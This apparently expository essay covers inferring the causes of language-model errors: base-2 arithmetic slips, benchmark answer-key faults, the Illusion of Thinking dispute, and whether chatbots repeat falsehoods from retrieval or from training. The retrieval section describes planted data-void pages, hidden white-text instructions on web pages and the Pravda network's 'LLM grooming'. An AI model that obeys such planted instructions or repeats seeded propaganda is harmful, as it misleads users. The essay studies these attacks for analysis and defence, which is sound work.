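# What a language model's wrong answers reveal about its training data and internal mechanisms

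## What a wrong answer can be evidence of

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, an ability it learns from a very large body of writing. Developers of commercial models seldom publish that writing, and nobody can tell how a model works just by reading the billions of numbers inside it. But anyone can observe its mistakes by asking it questions. Some mistakes come and go at random, while others, called systematic errors, recur in the same form when someone repeats or rewords the question. Researchers look for an error pattern, which is a regularity, beyond what chance would produce, in the questions a model gets wrong or the wrong answers it gives. They then try to infer a cause from the pattern.

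*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) includes a useful example, a word problem in which Rick killed 1010 wolves and 1111 cougars last night. Today he killed 11 times as many wolves as cougars, and 11 fewer cougars than the night before. The problem asks how many animals he killed and ends with an instruction to calculate in base 2, where 11 means three and 1111 means fifteen. The model's solution contains the step 11 * 1111 = 12221.

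That step has two errors. The model multiplied 1111 when it should have used the current number of cougars, which is 1111 − 11 = 1100, or twelve. Its product is also wrong, because 11 times 1111 in base 2 is 101101, or forty-five. The model's figure, 12221, can't be a base-2 number because it contains the digit 2, but it is the product of 11 and 1111 in base ten.

### Where the error could have arisen

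Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, separates the production of an answer into seven stores of information: the raw input, the token history, the codec, the model specification, the work state, the scores and selection, and the rendered output. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, often pieces of words or groups of digits, following the rules in the codec. The model uses its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, to turn those tokens into activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. It then uses the activations to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding policy picks one token, the program appends it to the history, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

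Once 12221 is appended to the history, every later step takes it as input, so the final total will probably be wrong even if the rest of the arithmetic is correct. The instructions for marking wrong tokens in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* therefore exclude any token whose error comes from earlier tokens.

Boman's scheme covers only what happens when a model answers a question, so it has no separate place for training. The table adds the missing places and fits them to the scheme.

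| Place | What could have gone wrong with 12221 | Position in Boman's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "As cougars" could mean last night's cougars, which would account for the 1111 | Raw input |
| The answer key, the list of answers that a test counts as correct | A key worked out in base ten would mark 12221 right and the true product wrong | Outside the pipeline |
| Retrieved text, pages that the system fetches when someone asks and places in the input | A page of ordinary arithmetic could contain the product | Raw input |
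| The tokenizer | The digits of 1111 could reach the model as one unit or as several | Codec |
| Pretraining text, the large body of writing on which the model first learns to predict | Most written multiplication is in base ten, and this very product may occur in it | Model specification |
| Post-training, further training on chosen examples and rewards | Model solutions in base ten could instil a habit that the instruction fails to override | Model specification |
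| The learned procedure | The model could multiply correctly in the wrong base | Model specification and work state |
| The choice of output token | A random draw could land on a token with a low score | Scores and selection |

The answer key has its own row because it can also be at fault. Boman defines an error as an output outside the set of admissible answers for a given input. If that set is badly drawn up, even a perfect pipeline will produce "errors".

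The rows are also less separate than they look. A fault of selection, the last row, can produce the same error every time the question is asked. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes selection errors under greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the highest-scoring token. The probability of the right answer can be split among several spellings, such as "Saint" and "St", while a rival answer has all of its probability on one token. In an invented example, if "Saint" and "St" each have a probability of 0.25 and the rival has 0.3, the right answer has the higher total, 0.5, but the program picks the rival. An observer who sees this error repeated will conclude that the model never learned the fact. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) treats a related failure, in which the activations encode the correct value but the model outputs a different one.

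When a model miscounts the letters in a word, the error doesn't by itself show that the tokenizer is at fault, though the usual explanation is that the model receives chunks and never sees the letters. Boman points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of the times it occurs in the word's tokens. If a tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the count of r is 1 + 0 + 2. A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. Boman proposes three ways to test whether a given model does so: feeding in the same string under different valid divisions into tokens; varying the word's length and its repeated letters while holding the number of tokens fixed; and supplying a correct letter-by-letter spelling, then corrupting it. The paper has no results from these tests yet, but it cites a study of several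 models by Fu and colleagues. In that study, letter-counting errors had little to do with how frequent a word or token was, and more to do with the length of the string, the number of tokens and repetitions of the letter.

More than one row can apply to the same wrong answer. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) concludes that false outputs rarely come from a single mechanism and usually reflect data, training and inference acting together. The specimen roughly fits that description, since the 1111 may have come from an awkward sentence and the 12221 from a tendency to work in base ten.

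### Why mistakes identify their source

If the model had written 100100, the correct number of wolves, it might have multiplied in base 2, converted to base ten and back, reproduced a solution from its training text, or copied one from a page in its input. Every method that works gives the same number, so a correct answer is poor evidence of which one the model used. A random slip, however, could produce any of the 90,000 five-digit numbers, so it is hard to believe that the model arrived at exactly the base-ten product by accident.

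Publishers exploited this long before anyone applied it to computers. In the 1980s Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas company, accused Feist Publications of copying its telephone directory. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Taken alone, 1,305 of those prove rather little, because two honest compilers who list the same subscribers will print the same names and numbers. The other four subscribers did not exist. Rural had inserted them to detect copying. (Rural lost anyway. The Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co* (1991) reversed the judgment in its favour: an invented subscriber can show that copying took place, and whether the law protects the copied material is another matter.)

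Editors of dictionaries and encyclopedias have set similar traps. Richard Steins's encyclopedia included a biography of Lillian Mountweazel, a photographer its editors had made up. Languagehat's blog post *esquivalience or releasing giant turtles* quotes the explanation he gave the *New Yorker*: "If someone copied Lillian, then we'd know they'd stolen from us." Curzan (2014), in *Dictionaries and the idea of "real words"*, recounts that the second edition of the *New Oxford American Dictionary* contained an invented word beginning with e. It was "esquivalience", supposedly the wilful avoidance of one's official duties. The book-trade magazine Quill and Quire (2005) passed on a report that the word had appeared on Dictionary.com, which credited it to *Webster's New Millennium*. So the trap worked, in that the word's presence on the website points to Oxford as the origin, but it doesn't show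 how many other sources the word passed through on the way.

A trap also stops being reliable evidence of copying once the invented item appears elsewhere. Between the wars, two mapmakers at the firm General Drafting invented a hamlet in New York State called Agloe, an anagram of their initials. A real building at the spot later took the name, so another mapmaker could print "Agloe" after visiting the place, without copying the map. Similarly, a language model could now learn "esquivalience" from any of the articles about the hoax. Phrases that researchers plant in training text could lose their value as evidence in the same way.

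Editors of ancient and medieval works have the most developed theory of this kind of evidence. The author's original is usually lost, so the editor tries to arrange the surviving handwritten copies of copies in a family tree. Paolo Chiesa, in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), illustrates the method with Seneca's *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the emperor Claudius that survives in three main manuscripts. In one passage Augustus asks what he should say of so many and such illustrious murdered men. The St Gallen manuscript has the correct "ac talibus", while the London and Valenciennes manuscripts both have "actibus", which makes no sense there. Any number of scribes could copy the correct words without their manuscripts being related, but two scribes are much less likely to arrive at "actibus" independently, so Chiesa infers a lost copy from which both manuscripts descend. The same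 two manuscripts also have "nimium" in place of the rare word "mimum". Chiesa gives this shared error no weight on its own, because scribes who did not recognise the rare word could easily have made the same substitution independently.

A useful error, then, must be one that two scribes are unlikely to make independently. Chiesa's chapter adds that it must also be hard to correct, because an alert scribe will otherwise remove the evidence. A scribe may also work from two manuscripts and take the better reading from each, which editors call contamination. The result can look like the best copy while showing no visible sign of its sources. By editors' standards, a language model is extremely contaminated, because pretraining blends an enormous number of sources and post-training may correct the mistakes that came with them. If a model's answers lack a source's mistakes, that is therefore only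 weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the source. The method is still useful for models, for example in testing whether two of them are related.

Paolo Trovato, in another chapter of Roelli's handbook, credits Paul Maas with the condition that a shared error be highly unlikely to arise twice independently. The entry *Error, indicative or significant*, in an online lexicon hosted by the University of Helsinki, notes that some scholars regard this as a matter of degree and have tried to give different errors different weights. An example in a companion entry, *Error, conjunctive*, shows why they might. Two manuscripts of a commentary by Thomas Aquinas share "divina" (divine things) where the sense requires "omnia" (all things). But the commentary is on a book about the names of God, so a tired scribe might well write "divina" without copying it from another manuscript. Following Maas,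 the entry calls for examining a manuscript's whole profile before concluding that it is related to another.

### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers a way to state the weight of an error. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed error if one cause is at work, divided by its probability under a rival cause:

likelihood ratio = P(error | cause) / P(error | rival)

The odds one should give the cause after seeing the wrong answer are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. Two invented cases show how much depends on the kind of error.

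Suppose a model produces a rare wrong phrase that occurs in a particular source. Suppose also that the probability of producing it is 0.3 if the source was in the model's training text and 0.001 if not, a ratio of 300. If an investigator initially thought it 1% likely that the source was in the training text, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 300 gives 300 to 99, or a probability of about 75%.

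In the second case, the wrong answer is a common misconception. The model would repeat it with probability 0.6 if the source was in training and 0.5 if not, since it could have learned the idea almost anywhere. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the investigator's prior of 1% to only 1.2%. It would take 32 independent errors with this ratio to outweigh the one rare phrase. Independence is also hard to assume, because misconceptions often appear together, and a single web page may contain a dozen.

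In the first case, the main concern is an error in the 0.001. The 0.3 could be wrong by a third without changing the conclusion much. But if other websites have quoted the phrase, and the probability of producing it without the source is 0.01, the ratio drops to 30 and the conclusion from 75% to 23%. The same thing happened with Agloe. After finding a striking match, an investigator should spend most of the remaining effort looking for other explanations.

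### Three strengths of claim

A paper that traces errors to a cause may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the errors are consistent with the cause. The answer 12221, for example, is consistent with a model that multiplies in base ten, but it is equally consistent with a model that reproduces a line memorised from its training text without multiplying at all.

A stronger claim is that the errors favour the suspected cause over named rivals, which the likelihood ratio measures. The answer 12221 is far more likely under base-ten multiplication than under a random slip, but hardly more likely than under memorisation, which would also produce 12221. Separating multiplication from memorisation requires new base-2 problems with numbers so long that nobody is likely to have written down their products. A model that calculates in base ten should keep giving base-ten products, while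 a model that relies on memory should start giving something else. Even then there may be a confound, another factor that varies with the suspected cause and could produce the same errors. For instance, longer numbers contain more tokens, and a model might lose track of them whatever its method. A likelihood ratio between two causes also provides no evidence against a third that nobody named.

The strongest claim is that an intervention has shown the cause. The investigator changes the model's activations, its components or its training data, and sees whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Boman uses the word more broadly, for changes to the input and the decoding policy as well, and measures the effect of changing stage *j* as a difference in error rates:

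Δ*ⱼ* = (error rate before the change) − (error rate after it)

If a model gets 80 of 100 base-2 problems wrong, and 50 wrong once somebody inserts a correct first step into its working, Δ is 0.3 (the numbers are again invented). According to Boman, a positive Δ shows that the system is sensitive to that change at that stage, but not that the stage was the only cause of the errors. A change at one stage affects all later stages, so a correct first step would help a model that misread the question as much as one that multiplied incorrectly. Nor does a Δ of zero show that the change had no effect, because a change that corrects twenty answers and spoils twenty others also produces a Δ of zero.

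The most direct way to test whether a model's mistake came from a particular source in its training text is to retrain the model without that source. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, so they will mostly have to support their claims about where its mistakes came from by comparing them with rival explanations.

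## Establishing that the errors form a pattern

Before comparing explanations for a set of wrong answers, an investigator needs to establish that the errors are real and form a pattern. The first two checks are whether the answers are actually wrong and whether the grading program read them correctly. These checks are the easiest and require no theory of how the model works, and several published patterns have failed one of them. The investigator then repeats the question many times, rewords it, compares the results with chance, and finally tests the suspected pattern on new questions.

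### Checking the answer key and the grading

The mistakes that look most systematic deserve the most suspicion, because the test itself may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the recorded answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of over 12,000 questions, many with ten options. On 160 questions, every model was marked wrong. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right, so the agreement was not good evidence of a shared misconception. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the problem probably gets worse as models improve, because when models make fewer real mistakes, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

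*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It describes a test of 200 puzzles in which three clues point to one Dutch word. A program compared each answer with the key, and the authors then read every answer it had marked wrong for three models and one person. One puzzle asks for a car model, a type of aircraft and a wild animal. The key had "eend" (duck, and also the Dutch nickname of a small Citroën), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered "jaguar", which fits at least as well. Of the 28 answers marked wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, three were correct. None of the 188 marked wrong for Fietje 2 Instruct, a small Dutch model, were correct.

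Van Noord and Voors also read the 532 other wrong answers that had come up at least six times across their experiments, because correcting the answer key only for the models under review would have been unfair to the rest. They accepted three as correct. In all, they added seven alternatives to the key and rescored everything. The scores barely changed, so most of the errors were real.

The same review found that blank responses had been counted as wrong answers. They made up 17 of Luna's 47 wrong answers and seven of Sol's 28. The models had run out of tokens before answering, mostly while cycling through the same few candidates. A blank is a failure, but it contains no wrong word, so an investigator who groups blanks with wrong words is studying two behaviours at once.

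The program that gives the model its questions can also cause errors. Early versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, reported that GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 at low reasoning effort. This seemed to show that the model's success depended on how much it reasoned. A later version withdraws the claim because no saved script reproduced the score and a rerun on the same 11 scenarios gave 11 out of 11. The most likely explanation is a fault in the test program, which had caused a similar problem with GPT-5.3.

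### Asking again, and asking differently

If the key and the grading hold up, the next step is to ask the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a consistent part, the bias, and a part that varies from run to run, the variance:

error = bias² + variance

One version of this uses the Brier score, which measures squared distance from the right answer. Suppose two imaginary models, Steady and Scattered, each answer the same question ten times. The question has four options, and A is right. Steady picks A once and B nine times. Scattered picks A once and B, C and D three times each. Both are right 10% of the time.

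Steady's average answer, written as proportions, is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), and Scattered's is (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Bias² is the squared distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
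| Steady | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| Scattered | 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 40% |
| A model that guesses at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. The random guesser has no systematic tendency, but half of its error still counts as bias because its average answer is some way from the right one. A large bias is therefore a reason to check which wrong answer keeps coming back, and if none does, there may be nothing to diagnose.

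Their measurements cover Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 answers per question. These models date from 2025, and the figures may not carry over to their successors. The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that varied between runs. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when the answers to each question were split at the median length, the longer half were still more erratic, though about as accurate. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones, but on the hardest questions the trend was noisy and either flat or reversed. Someone looking for systematic errors should therefore probably start with questions that a large model answers quickly and still gets wrong.

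Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers in groups. Averaging *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* and left the bias unchanged, so the errors that remain after averaging 30 answers are mostly the consistent ones. Thirty answers still give only a rough estimate of how often a model makes a particular mistake. If the true rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. The answers must also be sampled with some randomness, because greedy decoding makes almost any error look systematic.

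Repeating a question can't show whether the error depends on its wording. In the wolves-and-cougars problem, for example, the 1111 may have come from the ambiguous phrase "as cougars". To separate this misreading from an arithmetic error, an investigator could ask instead for eleven times the number of cougars killed *today*. If the ambiguity caused the 1111, that answer should disappear. If the model also tends to multiply in base ten, it should now write 12100, the base-ten product of 11 and 1100, instead of the correct base-2 answer, 100100.

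Prompts can also be reworded mechanically. van Noord and Voors gave every model each puzzle with its three clues in all six possible orders, and found that order had little systematic effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 30 answers to each general-knowledge or science question, three with each of ten different sets of worked examples. Their variance therefore combines random variation between samples with sensitivity to the surrounding text. That is fine for their purpose, but someone diagnosing a particular error would want to measure the two separately.

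### Comparing with chance

Models will sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance. When 37 models all miss a ten-option question, each has chosen one of nine wrong options. If they chose at random, the most popular wrong option would be chosen by about eight of the 37, a share of 0.226, by Bradley's approximation. On the 160 questions that every model missed, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 0.226 and 1, so the models clearly favoured the same wrong options.

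That baseline is easy to beat, however, because some wrong options are silly and a competent model will reject them. If every model ruled out six of the nine and guessed among the other three, the same approximation would give 0.47. A pattern that beats random choice among all the options may therefore only show that the models can recognise bad ones.

A score can also be too low for chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, in shuffled order. With no information about the answers it should get about 25 right. Suppose it gets 10. The probability of doing that badly by luck is

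P(10 or fewer right) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 10, ≈ 0.00014

or about 1 in 7,000. A model can't avoid the right answers so reliably unless its output depends on something that distinguishes them from the wrong ones. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who feign memory loss: someone who remembers nothing should still guess right at the chance rate.

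A model can score far below chance without knowing the right answers. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, and a model that has absorbed a common misconception will choose them more often than a random guesser would. A grading program that reads every letter one place too far along would also give a very low score, even to a model that knew nearly everything, so a score far below chance is a good reason to check the grading again.

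The calculation also needs many different questions. Bradley took nine three-option questions about short passages, withheld the passages, and gave each question to OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time, while a random guesser would have been right about 400 times. A fixed preference for the wording of one option would explain a score this far below chance, since such a preference would land on a wrong option two times out of three. When Bradley showed only the options, without the question, GPT-4o still favoured the same option on one of these three questions but favoured a different one on another. In the first case, its original answer may not have depended on the question.

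### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a group at Apple published a pattern of errors that drew wide press coverage, and other researchers soon put it through most of these checks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step:

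- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping, in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.
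- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given arrangement.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which differed between models. Near that point, the models also began to write out less of their working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning.

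The best-known objection came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The simulator had marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles, a scoring error that invalidates the results for those sizes.

Lawsen's other main objection was about length. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that the Apple group allowed. But accuracy collapsed at seven to nine disks, well short of that limit. (An earlier version of the comment had put the limit near the collapse by wrongly assuming that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step.) Lawsen therefore argued that models cut their answers short by choice, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too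 long". When asked instead for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always succeeded, though on few trials. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi. A model can reproduce one without being able to carry out the moves, which is the ability the Apple group had tested.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They kept the main claim, and their best evidence is where the errors occur. The eight-disk puzzle needs 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If the model had only stopped early, the moves it listed would have been correct. The group also reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed. With eight disks, it did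 worse than the 18.2% it had solved with sampling.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks, so long output can't be the whole explanation. In River Crossing, by contrast, when the tests were restricted to solvable cases, the model coped with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had little difficulty when the boat held two. It had trouble mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The failure at three pairs with a boat for two, which the Apple group had treated as a sign of a general limitation, seems to have been a limitation of the particular models they tested.

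In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found steep falls. The paper calls for some caution because it lists sizes for commercial models whose developers haven't published them. They hypothesize that a model which really follows a procedure should decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. I think their own arithmetic is evidence against this.

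If each move in the Tower of Hanoi is right with probability *p*, a solution of *L* moves is right with probability *p*ᴸ. Each extra disk roughly doubles *L*, so accuracy falls steeply even if the error rate per move stays constant.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed account along these lines. They suppose that small inaccuracies accumulate as a model works through many similar tokens, and that a wrong token comes out once the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

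accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table applies both formulas to the Tower of Hanoi, with invented values: a slip rate of 0.5% per move, and *r* = 0.0001 with *c* as the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with constant slips | Accuracy with accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 46% |
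| 8 | 255 | 28% | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 4% |

The method is the same for nine disks as for five, even though the right-hand column looks like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. The formula mostly fitted well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A good fit doesn't prove that the noise arises where they suppose, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. It does show that we can't tell from the curve alone whether a model has no procedure or follows one imperfectly.

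More detailed records of the errors might reveal a pattern. *LEAD* (2026) describes versions of the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in which the prompt supplies the strategy and the model must write down each move and the resulting position. These records can show whether the model chose a wrong move from a correctly recorded position or made a correct move and then recorded the new position incorrectly.

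Models newer than those of 2025 still fail on long tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on a different kind of problem. Each solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127 steps, and at 255 steps one solved 1 of 100 and the other solved none. When they could write and run code, 44 of 50 answers were right. Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools because they wanted to test reasoning, which is a reasonable choice for that purpose. But their results support a narrower conclusion than the one they drew, which is that without tools, these models make real mistakes in long sequences of moves, well before they reach their output limit. Failures on the impossible crossings are not evidence of a weakness in the models, and the suddenness of the collapse doesn't show that they can't reason.

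### Testing the diagnosis on new questions

An investigator who looks through a list of errors for a pattern will usually find one. If someone tries 20 unrelated patterns, each with a 5% chance of seeming to fit by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to fit. The remedy is to write down what the pattern predicts and then ask the model questions that weren't used to find the pattern.

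Research on schoolchildren shows how to choose those questions. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) catalogued the faulty procedures, or "bugs", behind pupils' subtraction mistakes. A pupil with a bug follows a definite method that differs from the correct one in some step, so a computer program with the same bug can predict the pupil's exact wrong answers.

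Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 27 = 35. Two known bugs produce this answer. One is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top (7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3). The other is to borrow ten for the units but forget to reduce the tens (12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3). Repeating the problem, or setting others whose units digits differ by five, would not show which bug the pupil has. The problem 53 − 27 would, because the correct answer is 26, the first bug gives 34 and the second gives 36.

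Even a diagnosis that predicts new answers may not last. Kurt VanLehn, who continued this research in the 1980s, retested pupils and found that their bugs were often unstable. A child who clearly showed one bug might show another a few days later, or switch between bugs during a single test. VanLehn proposed that pupils improvise when they reach a step they never properly learned, such as borrowing from a zero, and that they improvise differently at different times even though the gap in their knowledge remains.

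A language model could behave the same way, failing on every problem that requires a certain step but giving a different wrong answer each time. Most of that error would count as variance when measured by the model's answers, and an investigator who looked only for recurring wrong answers would dismiss it as noise. A retest should therefore record which questions the model gets wrong as well as what it writes.

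## Ruling out text the model was shown at the time

A chatbot can make the same mistake on every retest, and on new questions of the same kind, without having learned it in training. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a false statement may come from a page the chatbot has just fetched. Investigators have to rule this out before they treat a wrong answer as evidence about training text.

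### How other text gets into an answer

Along with the user's question, the program gives the model the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. If the model responds with a search query, the program runs the search and adds passages from the pages it finds. This may happen several times, and anything in the input can influence the answer.

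A single page can affect the answer of a chatbot that searches the web. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) picked 56 topics on which the web had little reliable information and published one page on each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics, and their page turned up in the answer in 31% of conditions. The pages were new, so the models are very unlikely to have learned from them in training. The chatbots usually linked to the page, but in 1% of conditions they used its content without a link, so an answer with no citation may still come from a search.

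In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which puts a written summary above the search results, advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Readers soon found a joke comment on Reddit, about eleven years old, with the same advice and the same quantity. The match is good evidence that the comment was the source, but it does little to show whether the model was shown the comment at the time or had learned it in training, because a comment that old could have been in the training text. Retrieval is more likely, mainly because AI Overviews is built to summarise pages that Google's search engine has found.

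Instructions that the user can't see may also produce strange answers. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. Web pages can contain hidden instructions to the model, for instance in white text on a white background, which someone checking the page will miss. The model may even repeat as fact something the user asserted earlier in the conversation.

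### Testing where a statement came from

Suppose a chatbot repeats the false claim that an official in Ukraine's defence ministry stole $46 million. The table lists five tests an investigator could run.

| Test | Points to text in the input | Points to training | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a new conversation, with search off | The claim disappears | The claim comes back | Without search, the model may decline to answer and so hide what it learned |
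| Open the cited pages | A page has the claim, including its odd details | No page has it | The model may have read pages that it didn't cite |
| Paste in the page with $46 million changed to $64 million | The answer has the new figure | The answer keeps the old one | A model that had learned the claim might still follow the page |
| Ask about a false claim that first appeared after training ended | The model repeats it with search on and not with search off | Nothing can, if the cut-off date is right | Post-training may have added newer text |
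| Compare versions of the model | A version trained before the claim existed repeats it | With search off, only versions trained later repeat it | Versions differ in much besides their training text |

Changing the page is the most informative of these tests because it alters the suspected cause directly. An answer of $64 million would show that the model took the figure from the page. The model could still have learned the original claim in training, since a model with two sources for the same statement may use either. The question also has to be neutral, because "Who stole the $46 million?" puts the claim into the input even with search off.

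Outsiders can run only some of these tests on a commercial chatbot, because they normally can't read its standing instructions or every page it fetched. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface exposed its internal search queries, which would help an investigator, but they reported this to OpenAI as a vulnerability because attackers could use it too. Citations are also an incomplete record. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so the analysts had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

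An API, the interface through which programmers use a model, gives investigators more control because they can usually leave out the search tool and supply the pages by hand. But the API model may behave differently from the public chatbot. OpenAI and Mistral both made this objection to an audit by the British think tank Demos, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). OpenAI added that the model tested had since been retired.

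### The Pravda websites

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024, though few people read them. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suspected that the articles were meant for machines to read, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

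In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published Sadeghi and Blachez's audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). They reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Others took this as a finding about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* both said the network's articles had made their way into the chatbots' training data.

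The audit is ambiguous about whether the chatbots drew on retrieved text or training data. The full report, which the AI Incident Database has reposted, first accuses the network of infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data" and later describes the saturation of training data. Its examples mostly point to retrieval. One chatbot attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump to a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit. Developers need far longer than that to train and release a model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching.

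Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a rival audit on 22 April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got much lower percentages.

| | NewsGuard's audit | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
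| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ far more in how often chatbots repeated the claims than in how often they linked to the network, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the prompts and the scoring. Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral. Another third assumed that the claim was true, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and the rest tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Such wording can affect which sources appear in the answers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, used new accounts to collect 300 answers about the war, and found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for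 questions that demanded support for a fixed opinion.

The scoring explains less. Of the answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda, 20 didn't confirm the claim but called it unverified or wrote of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard might have counted these as misinformation. Adding all 20 to the 21 answers that did confirm a claim gives 41 of 416, or 10%. (Other answers may have repeated a claim with a caveat and without a Pravda link, so the true figure under NewsGuard's rule could be higher.)

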